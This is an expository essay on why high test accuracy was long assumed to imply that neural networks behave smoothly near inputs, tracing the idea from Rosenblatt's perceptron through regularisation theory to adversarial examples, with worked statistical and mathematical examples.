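# The assumption that neural networks generalise smoothly to nearby inputs, and how adversarial examples challenged it

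## Why test accuracy does not guarantee stability near an input

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a computer tunes on examples until the function gives useful answers. For decades, most researchers expected a network that did well on new data to also treat two almost identical inputs almost identically. They seldom stated this assumption separately, since it seemed to come with good performance. Then *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that accurate networks could misclassify images they had previously classified correctly after the pixels were changed by amounts people could hardly see. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples. The finding surprised the field, but it did not contradict any statistical guarantee.

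### From pixels to a test score

An image classifier is a function that assigns each image to one of a fixed set of classes. Its input is a list of numbers, one per pixel. A 28-by-28 greyscale picture of a handwritten digit is a list of 784 numbers between 0 and 1, or equivalently a point in 784-dimensional space. A neural network classifier multiplies this list by a table of weights, applies a simple non-linear rule to each result (such as replacing negative numbers with zero) and passes the new list to the next layer, which does the same with its own weights. The last layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer.

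The weights start out random. Researchers train the network by choosing a loss, a number that grows as the network's scores depart from the correct labels, and averaging it over a set of labelled examples. A program then lowers this average by gradient descent. It uses calculus to find whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would reduce the loss, changes every weight slightly in that direction, and repeats the process many thousands of times. The program computes the loss only at the training examples, so unless someone adds altered copies of them, the loss does not directly depend on the network's scores at nearby inputs.

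A large enough network can fit its training examples perfectly, by memorising them if necessary, so its score on those examples is a poor guide to how it will do on others. Researchers therefore set some labelled data aside as a test set. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, summarises the practice as letting developers do anything they like with the training set, then ranking the results on the test set. MNIST, the collection of handwritten digits used in much of the early work in this area, has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images.

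### What 10,000 test images establish

Test error is the share of wrong answers on new examples from the same source as the training examples; test accuracy is the share of right ones. Behind the measured figure stands a quantity that nobody can observe directly, the probability that the network errs on a fresh draw from that source. Gorriz (2026), in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?*, keeps the two apart as the sample risk and the population risk:

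$$\hat R(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i)\neq y_i], \qquad R(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}[f(x)\neq y].$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $x_i$ is a test image, $y_i$ is its correct label, $n$ is the number of test images, and $D$ is the data distribution, which produces some images often, others rarely, and most arrangements of pixels almost never. When $R(f)$ is low, the network has average-case generalisation.

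An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 ties the two quantities together. For a fixed classifier and $n$ independent test images, the probability that $\hat R$ and $R$ differ by $t$ or more is at most $2\exp(-2nt^2)$. Suppose a network gets 100 of 10,000 test images wrong. Setting the bound equal to 0.05 and solving for $t$ gives

$$t=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2\times 10{,}000}}\approx 0.0136.$$

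With 95% confidence, the true error is within about 1.4 percentage points of the measured 1%, so it is below about 2.4%. This bound is cautious because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most variable results possible, whereas the results of a network that is nearly always right vary little. A variance-sensitive bound, with the constants Gorriz uses, puts the true error at most about 0.26 percentage points above the measured error.

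By Hoeffding's inequality, a network's accuracy on a large test set is very likely to be close to its accuracy on the distribution the images came from. This holds for any data distribution and any number of weights, provided the test images had no influence on the choice of network. Nagarajan (2021), in *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, shows why the same calculation fails on training data. For any one network, only a small share of the possible data sets would give a misleading score, but the inequality does not identify which ones. Training uses the data to select the network, so it may produce a network for which those data are misleading, such as one that memorises them.

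Reusing a test set for years could similarly inflate scores, since researchers keep the designs that happen to do well on it. But *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) cites Yadav and Bottou, who assembled a new test set for MNIST and found no overfitting. The high accuracies on MNIST were therefore real, and inflated scores do not explain the failures near the test images.

### A claim about every nearby point

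A classifier $f$ is locally stable at an input $x$ if it gives the same answer for every input within a stated small distance $\varepsilon$, meaning $f(x')=f(x)$ for all $x'$ with $\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon$. A single exception anywhere in this ball around $x$ refutes a claim of stability, whereas a test error of 1% allows for some misclassified inputs.

The size of the ball depends on how one measures a perturbation, the change added to the input. Three measures recur in this literature. The Euclidean length, written L2, is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The root-mean-square (RMS) change is the square root of the average squared pixel change. L-infinity is the largest change to any one pixel. On a 784-pixel image, the L2 length is $\sqrt{784}=28$ times the RMS change. Szegedy and colleagues needed an average RMS change of 0.058 to make one small digit network misclassify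 images, which corresponds to an L2 length of about 1.62.

Neither figure determines the L-infinity size. If every pixel changes by 0.058, about 15 of the 255 steps in an ordinary greyscale file, the result is a faint haze with an L-infinity size of 0.058. The same L2 length of 1.62 could instead come from three pixels that each change almost from black to white, which would look like three specks on a clean background. A distance is therefore only a rough measure of what people notice.

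Even a very small ball around an image contains a great many others. If each of a digit's 784 pixels can stay as it is or change by one grey level, the ball contains at least $2^{784}$ images, about $10^{236}$, and no person could tell them apart. The test set contains only 10,000 images, and almost no two of them are this close together.

In the example above, the network classified 9,900 test images correctly. Even if every one of those images had a misclassified neighbour in its ball, the measured error would still be 1%, with the same confidence interval. The test images are drawn from the data distribution, and the chance of drawing such a neighbour may be negligible.

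A one-dimensional example shows how a classifier can score perfectly on a test and still make errors close to every input. Suppose the inputs are numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, all belonging to one class, and the classifier is right everywhere except on 1,000 evenly spaced intervals, each $10^{-8}$ wide. Its true error rate is the total width of these intervals, or one in 100,000. A test with 10,000 random inputs has about a 90% chance of missing all the intervals and showing perfect accuracy, even though every input is within 0.0005 of one that the classifier gets wrong.

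Sampling inside the ball does not establish stability either. If a network correctly classifies 10,000 random neighbours of one digit, drawn from the set of $10^{236}$, then with 95% confidence it misclassifies fewer than 0.03% of the neighbours. But 0.03% of $10^{236}$ is $3\times10^{232}$ images. Random sampling, wherever it is done, only estimates the proportion of errors, and local stability requires that proportion to be exactly zero. A guarantee for randomly drawn inputs also does not cover an input that someone picks after studying the network. Nagarajan describes a similar difficulty for training data, where the network depends on the examples; here the dependence runs the other way.

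The statistician Cosma Shalizi discussed this problem with a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University in November 2014. His slides, *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers*, record a remark from the audience that a classifier could be wrong on a dense subset of inputs, one with members arbitrarily close to every point, without any effect on its average error. Shalizi agreed, though he doubted that anyone could prove such a set existed for pictures of dogs. He also speculated that training for good performance on the data distribution does not account for small-scale continuity, because even ten million images leave large gaps around each image in a space with so many dimensions.

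### How fast the scores can change

Something other than accuracy has to limit how much the network's output varies over a short distance. The usual measure is the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of change in a function's output to change in its input. If $F$ is the function from pixels to class scores, its Lipschitz constant is the smallest $L$ for which

$$\|F(x+r)-F(x)\|\le L\,\|r\|$$

holds for every input $x$ and every perturbation $r$.

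Together with the margin, the lead of the winning score over the runner-up, this number yields a guarantee. Moving the input by a distance $d$ changes the list of scores by a length of at most $Ld$. The worst such change lowers the leading score and raises its rival equally, which closes the gap between them by $\sqrt2\,Ld$. The answer therefore cannot change within a radius of

$$\frac{M(x)}{\sqrt2\,L},$$

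where $M(x)$ is the margin and both distances are L2 lengths. With a margin of 5 and a Lipschitz constant of 1, the radius is about 3.5. If the constant is 100, the same margin guarantees only 0.035, far less than the 1.62 of the digit example. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) draws the consequence that a large margin, without a known and small Lipschitz constant, is no evidence of robustness: an ordinary network may have a much wider margin at an image than a constrained one and lose it over a much shorter distance. Test accuracy is less informative still, because it registers only whether the correct class came out ahead.

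*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) presents a small Lipschitz constant as a sufficient condition for local stability, but a network with a large constant may still be stable around a particular image. The constant describes the steepest change anywhere, which may be in a region of pixel space that contains no photographs. Shalizi raised this as an objection to explaining adversarial examples by the constant. A local Lipschitz constant, which covers only the neighbourhood of one input, gives a tighter bound on how much the output can change there. However, *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds* (2021) notes that computing it exactly is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

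The same obstacle makes it hard to find the exact distance from an image to the nearest input that the network classifies differently. *Certifying Robustness via Topological Representations* (2025) explains that, in practice, researchers set upper and lower bounds on this distance. Finding a misclassified neighbour gives an upper bound on the stable radius, and a proof of the kind described above gives a lower bound.

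Ordinary networks have finite weights and activation functions whose output changes gradually, so their Lipschitz constants are finite. Every image with a clear winning class is therefore surrounded by a ball of inputs that the network assigns to the same class. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial inputs might be extremely improbable yet lie near virtually every test case, as the rational numbers lie near every real number. The comparison cannot be literally true of such a network, because misclassified inputs cannot come arbitrarily close to a correctly classified image with a clear winning class, the way rationals do to any real number. Stability in practice depends on whether the ball is larger or smaller than a change people can see.

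### Three claims that researchers ran together

Target smoothness is the assumption that very small changes to an input do not change the correct answer. Whether it holds depends on the objects being classified, or the people who label them, and on the size of the change, but not on any trained network. Altering enough pixels, for example, will turn a 3 into an 8. For some tasks, the assumption fails even for the smallest possible change. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, study rules that return "yes" only when an input meets every condition on a list. If an input meets them all, changing it so that it fails one condition changes the correct answer to "no".

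Learned smoothness is the assumption that the trained network's answer does not change under very small changes to the input. One can check it without knowing any correct answers, by comparing the network's outputs at $x$ and $x'$. A network that assigns every image to the same class satisfies the assumption without being accurate. A perfect classifier can also violate it, because its answer has to change wherever the correct answer differs between two neighbouring inputs.

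Definitions of an adversarial example differ over these cases. Diochnos and colleagues classify them by what the network's answer at $x'$ is compared with: its own answer at $x$, the correct answer at $x$, or the correct answer at $x'$. The three definitions agree if the network is right about $x$ and the correct answer is the same at both points, but otherwise they can differ widely. Only a comparison with the correct answer at $x'$ ensures that the network has made a mistake there. However, *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) points out that this comparison requires knowing the correct answer at points outside the data. Experimenters who instead use the label of $x$, which they already have, rely on target smoothness to assume that this label is also correct at $x'$. That is reasonable when the altered image looks the same to people.

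The remaining claim is the inference that a network with high test accuracy will have learned smoothness. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* sets out the reasoning in its opening pages, as many researchers then understood it. One expects a network that generalises well to withstand small perturbations, because a "small perturbation cannot change the object category of an image". This reason is target smoothness, a fact about objects, but the conclusion is about the network. To reach it, one has to assume that a network that classifies an image correctly will also classify very similar images correctly, although the test included none of them. That requires a further premise, that training produces a function that varies little over short distances, at least around the images people care about.

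## Generalisation by similarity, 1958 to 1988

Early neural network researchers had reason to expect similar inputs to produce similar outputs. Their networks stored all the examples in one shared set of connections, so a new input that activated many of the same units as an old one also produced much of the old response. Researchers called this effect generalisation and considered it one of the main attractions of neural networks.

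### The perceptron's shared cells

*The Perceptron* (Rosenblatt, 1958) described a hypothetical nervous system that learns to classify patterns of light. The light falls on a retina of sensory points, each either on or off. The points have random connections, some excitatory and some inhibitory, to a layer of association cells. A cell fires if its excitation exceeds its inhibition by at least a fixed threshold. The firing cells drive response units, which compete until one wins. During training, the experimenter forces the correct response, and every cell that fires gains "value", which strengthens its later effect on that response.

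Two stimuli are similar, on Rosenblatt's definition, if they tend to activate the same association cells. He stressed that this depends on how the perceiving system is organised as well as on the stimuli. His measure was $P_c$, the probability that a cell that responds to one stimulus also responds to another, and it rose to 1 in all his calculations as the two stimuli approached identity. The rise is steepest when a cell fires only if all its connections lead to lit points. For a cell with $x$ excitatory connections and no inhibitory ones,

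$$P_c=(1-L)^x,$$

where $L$ is the share of the first stimulus's lit points that are dark in the second. With ten connections, darkening 1% of the lit points leaves about 90% of the responding cells active. Darkening 10% leaves 35%, and darkening half leaves 0.1%. Lower thresholds make the decline gentler.

Rosenblatt then worked out how often a perceptron would respond correctly to stimuli it had never met. If the stimuli were random dots with arbitrary labels, it did no better than chance on new ones. It could still learn the old ones, and could tell them apart at better than chance even when they closely resembled one another. With distinct classes such as squares and circles, the probability of a correct response to a new stimulus approached the same limit as for a stimulus from the training series, and adding association cells brought that limit close to 1. The condition for beating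 chance was

$$P_{c12}<P_a<P_{c11}.$$

Here $P_a$ is the proportion of all cells that a stimulus activates, $P_{c11}$ is the average of $P_c$ for two members of the first class, and $P_{c12}$ is its average for members of different classes.

These results were mostly theoretical. Rosenblatt calculated the learning curves for squares and circles from measured parameters, and mentioned only briefly that simulations of a related design on an IBM 704 computer had confirmed the main predictions. The results were also averages over squares placed at random on the retina. A test square might share few points with any one training square, and the correct response came from its average overlap with the whole class. Rosenblatt's "probability of correct generalization" was close to what researchers now call test accuracy, and it does not establish that the response stays the same for each slightly altered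 square. A high $P_c$ means only that most of the same cells fire for the altered square. The response stays the same if the cells that changed carry too little value to overturn the winning response's lead.

### Memories built from dot products

*A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory* (Anderson, 1972) and *Correlation Matrix Memories* (Kohonen, 1972) analysed a simpler network, in which one can compute exactly how the response declines. Each output unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs. To associate an input pattern with an output pattern, the network changes each weight in proportion to the product of the activities of the two units it connects. To store several associations, it adds the changes together.

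Suppose the input pattern $x$ has eight elements, each +1 or −1, and the desired output is a single number $y$. The storage rule sets the weights to $w=yx/8$, and a probe $x'$ then produces the response

$$w\cdot x'=\frac{y\,(x\cdot x')}{8}.$$

The dot product $x\cdot x'$ multiplies the two patterns element by element and adds the results. If the probe is $x$ itself, every product is 1 and the sum is 8. Kohonen divided the sum by the squared length of the pattern, here also 8, so the response is exactly $y$. Flipping one element of the probe changes one product from 1 to −1, which lowers the sum to 6 and the response to $0.75y$. Two flips give $0.5y$, four give zero, and eight give $-y$.

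Anderson asked how close a probe has to be to a stored pattern for the network to recognise it. His recognition score, which compares the network's output with the probe, is proportional to the square of the cosine of the angle between probe and pattern. For a probe with one flipped element out of eight, the cosine is 0.75 and the score is 0.56 of its maximum. At 45 degrees, the score is half its maximum. When the patterns have many elements, very few random patterns lie that close to a stored one, so the network can recognise slightly altered patterns without accepting unrelated ones. Kohonen tested recall in a simulation with a retina of 140 points and 4,000 memory elements, each connected to two of the points at random. He stored two pictures in the same elements and presented keys that correlated strongly with one of them. The memory reconstructed the pictures with some gaps, which he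 attributed to the missing connections.

The gradual response can also cause errors when the memory holds more than one pattern. Suppose $x_1$ should produce +1 and $x_2$, which differs from it in one element, should produce −1. Each pattern also produces three-quarters of the other's response, so the output is $1-0.75=0.25$ for $x_1$ and −0.25 for $x_2$. Both outputs have the right sign but are weak. Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1988), in *Perspectives in Memory Research*, listed interference between related items among the severe limitations of these memories.

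An error-correcting rule, such as the one Widrow and Hoff published in 1960, removes the interference. It repeatedly changes the weights in proportion to the remaining error until the outputs are +1 and −1. In this example, starting from zero, it ends with a weight of size 1 on the element that distinguishes the two patterns and zero on the other seven. The network responds perfectly to both patterns, but flipping that one element of $x_1$ reverses the response, whereas in the original memory it reduced the response by only a quarter. The gradual decline therefore depended on both the storage rule and what the memory held. A rule that only reduces error will replace it with a sharp change if the examples require one, and nothing in the rule restricts sharp changes to where the examples require them, unless the designer adds a preference for smoother functions.

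### Chimpanzees, gorillas and onions

In *Parallel Distributed Processing*, a two-volume collection on networks as models of the mind, Rumelhart and McClelland (1986) traced their interest in such memories to conversations with Anderson that began in 1968. One chapter, *Distributed Representations*, by Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, gives the fullest account of why these networks generalise. In a local representation, each thing has its own unit, whereas in a distributed representation, each thing corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns.

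Someone who learns that chimpanzees like onions will probably think it more likely that gorillas do too. In a network with a local representation, the new fact changes only the chimpanzee unit's connections, so the modeller has to add a separate process to generalise to gorillas, such as letting activity spread between related units. Hinton and colleagues wrote that with a distributed representation, "this kind of generalization is automatic". The new fact changes connections from the units in the chimpanzee pattern, which also changes the gorilla pattern's effects if it uses many of the same units.

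Their account also covers exceptions. If the network later learns that gibbons and orangutans do not like onions, its estimate for gorillas should fall, though it may stay above its starting point. This requires part of the pattern to be identical for all apes and part to differ from one ape to the next. In the eight-element memory, suppose all four apes share four elements and any two of them agree on two of the remaining four. The dot product between any two apes is then 4, half its maximum. After the network learns an output of 1 for chimpanzees, gorillas produce 0.5. If an error-correcting rule then trains it to output 1 for chimpanzees and 0 for gibbons and orangutans, the output for gorillas falls to 0.25.

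Hinton and colleagues explained why storing one fact need not erase the others. Learning a pattern changes many weights slightly. For that pattern, the small changes all help and add up to a large effect, which they called a "conspiracy effect". For an unrelated pattern, some changes help and others hinder, so they mostly cancel. For related patterns they cancel less completely, so some of the learning carries over to them. Hinton and colleagues pointed out that this transfer counts as interference when the task is to remember unrelated items accurately. Later researchers found that new training could severely disrupt what a network had already learned. According to *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, they suspected that the cause was the single set of shared weights that also let the network generalise.

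### Who decides what is similar

The example works only if gorillas and chimpanzees have similar patterns, and in the early demonstrations the experimenter usually chose patterns that were similar. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) acknowledged that many successful cases of generalisation had depended on such choices. He then showed that a network could find suitable patterns itself. He trained one on propositions about the members of two families, one English and one Italian, and the patterns it learned made explicit some features of the people that the propositions only implied.

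Such a network needs hidden units, which lie between the input and the output and whose activity is not specified by the examples. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) described how to train them. The procedure works backwards from the output error to find how each weight contributed to it. Inputs that produce similar hidden patterns still tend to produce similar outputs, but training now determines which inputs those are, and they need not be close together in the input space.

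Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained a network called NETtalk in this way to pronounce English, a task in which the two kinds of similarity can diverge widely. The network's input was a window of seven letters, and its output was the sound of the middle one. At each position in the window, one of 29 units was active, so any two letters were equally far apart and replacing a single letter was the smallest possible change. Replacing the first letter of "gave" to make "have" changes the correct sound of the "a", so target smoothness does not hold for this task.

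NETtalk nevertheless generalised beyond its training words. With 120 hidden units, it got 98% of sounds right on the 1,000 common words used for training and, without further training, 77% on a dictionary of 20,012 words. Sejnowski and Rosenberg then grouped letter-sound pairs by the average hidden pattern each produced in a network with 80 hidden units. Vowels and consonants separated completely. Two more networks, trained from different random starting weights, ended with entirely different weights but nearly the same groupings. The similarities NETtalk learned were closer to a phonetic classification than to a measure of distance between strings of letters.

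### Damage and noisy input

Researchers had a further reason to think of these networks as stable. Damage tended to make performance decline gradually, a property they called graceful degradation. Rosenblatt expected that removing some association cells would slightly weaken everything the perceptron had learned without destroying any one discrimination. Kohonen calculated the effect for a memory that keeps only a random fraction $p$ of its connections. For one stored pattern with a key of $m$ elements, each +1 or −1, the noise in the recalled pattern, relative to the signal, is

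$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{mp}}.$$

With a key of 1,000 elements, the memory can lose 90% of its connections and still recall the pattern with noise of about 9.5%.

Sejnowski and Rosenberg damaged a trained NETtalk by adding a random number between $-d$ and $d$ to every weight. The weights had an average size of 0.77. Performance hardly changed until $d$ reached 0.5, then fell gradually as $d$ increased. A badly damaged network recovered quickly with retraining.

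Networks could also cope with errors in the input. Hinton and colleagues pointed out that people can recall something from a partly wrong description, and proposed that a network could do the same by treating the description as an incomplete pattern of activity. Connections between the units then push the activity towards a stable pattern, ideally the stored one that fits best. They conceded that this was easier to imagine than to make work. For units that switch on and off at random, they cited a guarantee that items that fit better are more likely to be the result. In the textbook *Connectionism and the mind*, Bechtel (2002) still listed graceful degradation and the capacity to generalise side by side among the attractions of the approach.

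However, tolerance of random damage is weak evidence of local stability. Random changes to the terms of a long sum partly cancel, whereas changes chosen to push the sum in one direction add up. This point became central to the linear explanation of adversarial examples in 2014. Kohonen's formula gives the typical error over random selections of connections, and Sejnowski and Rosenberg averaged over randomly damaged networks, so neither result shows the effect of the most harmful change of a given size.

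### Overlapping patterns and nearby pixels

This work gave most support to learned smoothness, one of three claims that researchers later treated as one. For a linear memory with one stored pattern, smoothness can be proved, because the response changes in proportion to the dot product of the input and the stored pattern. But in most of the demonstrations, the relevant distance was between patterns of activity that already represented the items being compared. Nobody had shown that two photographs with nearly the same pixels must produce nearly the same hidden pattern in a trained network with several layers. The simple perceptron came closest, because its association cells took their input directly from the retina, but each point on the retina was either on or off, so it could not represent a faint change to every pixel.

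The researchers mostly chose examples in which similar inputs had similar correct outputs. Chimpanzees and gorillas, for instance, had similar patterns because the modeller expected similar facts to be true of them. None of these experiments tested whether high test accuracy meant that a network had learned a smooth function. In the simplest memories, the same mechanism made responses to new inputs correct and made responses change gradually between neighbouring inputs, so there was little reason to measure the two separately. Error-correcting training with hidden units weakened that connection, because it adjusted the network only to produce correct outputs on the training examples.

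## Smoothness as a mathematical assumption, 1989 to 2012

Overlapping patterns explained why a network might treat similar inputs alike, but not why that should give the right answers. Poggio and Girosi (1989) offered an argument for this in *A Theory of Networks for Approximation and Learning*. They wrote that learning from examples amounts to reconstructing a surface from scattered points, and that the points alone never determine the surface. The learner has to make a further assumption, and smoothness was among the weakest that would suffice.

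### A surface through scattered points

An input is like a position on a map, and the correct output is like the height of the ground there. A training example gives the height at one position. Storing the examples produces a look-up table, and generalising means estimating the height at positions that are not in the table. The map has 784 dimensions if the input is a digit image with 784 pixels, and the height can only be 0 or 1 if the task is classification.

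Infinitely many surfaces pass through any finite set of points, and they can differ by any amount between those points. Poggio and Girosi therefore called the problem ill-posed, meaning that the data do not determine a unique solution. Errors in the measured heights add to the difficulty, because the true surface may then not pass through the points.

Poggio and Girosi used the telephone directory, which maps names to numbers, as an example where generalisation is impossible. Someone who has memorised every entry still cannot work out a new subscriber's number, because people with similar names do not have similar numbers. Generalisation is possible elsewhere, they argued, because the world is usually redundant when described at the right level. In particular, it may be smooth, so that a small change in the input causes a correspondingly small change in the output. Stronger assumptions help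 more where they hold, for example that the surface is flat or that shifting an image leaves its class unchanged. Poggio and Girosi also allowed that some surfaces might be smooth only in pieces, with jumps between them.

All of this concerns the correct answers, so it supports target smoothness, but Poggio and Girosi also wanted the network itself to be smooth. Some researchers had justified multilayer networks with Andrey Kolmogorov's 1957 theorem, which shows that any continuous function of many variables can be built exactly from continuous functions of one variable. Poggio and Girosi considered the theorem almost irrelevant to learning, partly because some of those one-variable functions are extremely irregular. In a network that learns, they wrote, "the representation must be smooth in order to generalize and be stable against noise". They thus made smoothness a condition of both good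 generalisation and stability, which is close to the later belief that a network that generalises well will also be stable.

### A penalty for roughness

Regularisation builds the assumption into the training. Instead of asking only for a function $f$ that fits the examples, one minimises

$$\sum_i \bigl(f(x_i)-y_i\bigr)^2+\lambda\,\|Pf\|^2 .$$

The sum is the error on the training data. The operator $P$ usually takes derivatives of $f$, so the penalty $\|Pf\|^2$ is large for a rough function and small for a smooth one. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error. At $\lambda=0$ only the fit to the data counts, and as $\lambda$ grows, the solution becomes smoother and fits less closely. If the noise in the data is Gaussian, the function that minimises the whole expression is also the most probable one given the data and a prior belief that smoother functions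 are more probable.

For many choices of $P$, the solution is a network with one hidden layer, which has one unit per training example. Each unit's activity depends only on the distance between the new input and that unit's example, often through a Gaussian (a bell curve). The output is a weighted sum of these activities.

A case with two training examples shows what the penalty does. Suppose the examples lie about a third of the Gaussian's width apart, so that each activates the other's unit at 0.9 of its maximum of 1. If their labels are +1 and −1 and $\lambda=0$, the weights are +10 and −10, and the network fits both labels exactly ($10-9=1$). With $\lambda=0.1$, the weights shrink to +5 and −5 and the outputs to +0.5 and −0.5. If both labels are +1 instead, the same $\lambda$ lowers the outputs only to 0.95. The penalty therefore halves the slope of a function that changes sharply between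 two neighbours but has little effect on one that is nearly level.

Such networks also worked. According to Poggio and Girosi, a crude version outperformed NETtalk on NETtalk's own pronunciation task.

In *Regularization Theory and Neural Networks Architectures*, Girosi, Jones and Poggio (1995) extended the theory to many more kinds of network, each corresponding to a different smoothness penalty. They described the assumption as similar inputs corresponding to similar outputs. To express this mathematically, they measured how much a function oscillates by filtering out its slow variation and computing the energy of what remains.

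These are different properties. A straight line does not oscillate, however steep it is, so a penalty on curvature does not penalise it. Many of the penalties in this theory similarly exempt some functions, usually a set of simple polynomials. Yet the local stability guaranteed by a Lipschitz constant depends on steepness, and a function that does not bend can still change its output a great deal over a short distance.

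The assumption was also hard to apply to classification, because a classifier's answer has to jump from one class to another somewhere. Girosi and colleagues applied the assumption to the boundary between the classes instead, arguing that generalising from examples would be impossible if that boundary were not smooth. But smoothness does not determine how far the boundary is from any particular image, so even a perfectly flat boundary can pass very close to a photograph that the network classifies correctly.

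The theory also did not extend to the networks that most people were training. Girosi and colleagues found it seemingly impossible to derive the usual S-shaped activation function directly from a smoothness penalty. Ordinary back-propagation corresponds to the regularised cost with $\lambda$ set to zero, so any smoothness in the result must come from elsewhere, such as the network's design or the path that training takes.

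### How much smoothness would be enough

Citing results by the statistician Charles Stone, Poggio and Girosi concluded that learning a function in more than about ten dimensions takes an impractical number of examples unless one assumes a high degree of smoothness or knows something else about the function.

Girosi and colleagues gave a rate for a related problem, that of representing a function with a limited number of parameters. If the function has $s$ continuous derivatives and $d$ inputs, the error of a method with $n$ parameters shrinks no faster, in general, than

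$$n^{-s/d}.$$

Halving the error therefore takes $2^{d/s}$ times as many parameters. For a function with ten inputs and two continuous derivatives, that is 32 times as many. For the 784 inputs of a digit image and the same two derivatives, the factor is $2^{392}$, or about $10^{118}$. The function would need about 157 continuous derivatives to reduce that factor to 32.

Since networks did learn to read digits, they must have benefited from something more specific than the smoothness implied by a couple of derivatives. Poggio and Girosi agreed that in practice one has to supply further knowledge, and they expected invariances, such as giving the same output wherever an object appears, to matter a great deal. They argued that smoothness was necessary but did not claim that it was sufficient.

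Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, a preprint, proved a recent version of the ill-posedness argument for networks trained by gradient descent. Take any network $F(w,z)$ with weights $w$ and input $z$, choose an unseen input $z_\star$, and define a second network

$$\tilde F(w,z)=F(w,z)+\psi(z)\,\phi(w).$$

The function $\psi$ is a bump on the input space that is zero at every training input but not at $z_\star$. The function $\phi$ depends only on the weights, and training changes its value.

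At the training inputs, the extra term is zero whatever the weights are, so it changes neither the outputs nor their derivatives with respect to the weights. Gradient descent uses nothing else. Starting from the same weights, the two networks therefore go through exactly the same sequence of weights and training losses. At $z_\star$, however, training changes their outputs by amounts that differ by

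$$\psi(z_\star)\,\bigl[\phi(w_{\text{end}})-\phi(w_{\text{start}})\bigr].$$

If the outputs start equal at $z_\star$, where the bump has height 1, and $\phi$ rises from 0 to 5 during training, they end up 5 apart there.

Both networks can be infinitely differentiable, because even a narrow bump can have derivatives of every order. Smoothness in this sense, which is common in mathematics, therefore does not rule out such a bump. The proof also does not require $z_\star$ to be far from the training data. It could be one grey level away from a training image, and if the bump were narrow enough, a test of average accuracy would almost certainly miss it.

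The theorem shows that even a complete record of the training cannot rule out such bumps without some further fact about the network. It does not show that ordinary networks have them, because the second network is an artificial construction. Litman and Guo also proved that, with limits on the size of the derivatives, the network's behaviour at the training points constrains its behaviour elsewhere, and that the constraint tightens as the largest gap between training points shrinks. For $n$ examples that fill $d$ dimensions, though, the gap shrinks only as $n^{-1/d}$, so halving it in ten dimensions takes 1,024 times as many examples. They noted that the resulting bound is useful only if the number of controlled derivatives is much larger than the dimension of the data.

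### Training on noisy copies

Practitioners had a simpler way to encourage smoothness, which was to add a little random noise to the input each time they presented a training example and keep the label the same. In *Neural Smithing*, Reed and Marks (1999) stated the underlying assumption that a slight change to the input should leave the correct output nearly unchanged. Keeping the label fixed therefore assumes target smoothness, and training on the noisy copies is meant to produce learned smoothness.

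The noise also changes the target the network is trained to fit. The original examples specify the output only at isolated points. With noise added, the effective target at any position is an average of the training labels, weighted towards nearer examples. Because this target is defined everywhere, a large network has to use its spare capacity to fit it and cannot form an arbitrary surface between the examples.

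Reed and Marks illustrated the effect with a network that had 671 weights but only 31 training points, each with two coordinates. They deliberately trained it for too long, producing a contorted boundary between the classes. When they retrained it from the same starting weights for the same time, but added Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 to the inputs, the boundary was much smoother. The comparison shows the shape of the boundary, not performance on new data, and inputs with only two coordinates leave few directions in which the network could fail.

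Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, worked out what the noise does mathematically. Tikhonov regularisation is the kind of penalty on derivatives that Poggio and Girosi had used. Consider a network with a single output $y(x)$ and a target $t$, and add to the input a noise vector $\xi$ whose components have mean zero and variance $s^2$ and are uncorrelated with one another. For small noise, the output is approximately

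$$y(x+\xi)\approx y(x)+\sum_i \xi_i\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}+\frac12\sum_{i,j}\xi_i\xi_j\frac{\partial^2 y}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}.$$

Now subtract the target, square the result and average over the noise. A single $\xi_i$ averages to zero. A product $\xi_i\xi_j$ averages to $s^2$ when $i=j$ and to zero otherwise. Dropping everything smaller than $s^2$ leaves

$$\bigl\langle (y(x+\xi)-t)^2\bigr\rangle\approx (y-t)^2+s^2\sum_i\left(\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\right)^2+s^2\,(y-t)\sum_i\frac{\partial^2 y}{\partial x_i^2}.$$

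The sum of squared slopes is a roughness penalty. The last term is a problem because it has no lower bound, so a program that minimised the expression directly might drive it down indefinitely. Earlier analyses had stopped at this point.

Bishop showed that the last term disappears at the minimum. The function with the lowest squared error is the one that gives the average target at each input, and small noise moves that solution only by an amount of order $s^2$. If one averages over the targets that occur at a given $x$, the factor $y-t$ is therefore itself of order $s^2$, and the whole term is of order $s^4$. What remains is the ordinary squared error plus

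$$s^2\,\bigl\langle\|\nabla y(x)\|^2\bigr\rangle,$$

where the gradient $\nabla y$ is the list of slopes with respect to each input. A straight line makes a good check, because the expansion is then exact. With a slope of 3 and noise of standard deviation 0.1, the noise adds $0.01\times 9=0.09$ to the average squared error.

The result holds when the noise is small, with zero mean and uncorrelated components of equal variance, though it need not be Gaussian. The data set also has to be large, and the network has to be flexible enough to come close to the average target everywhere. Even then, the equivalence is only between the functions that minimise the two costs, and the costs can differ elsewhere.

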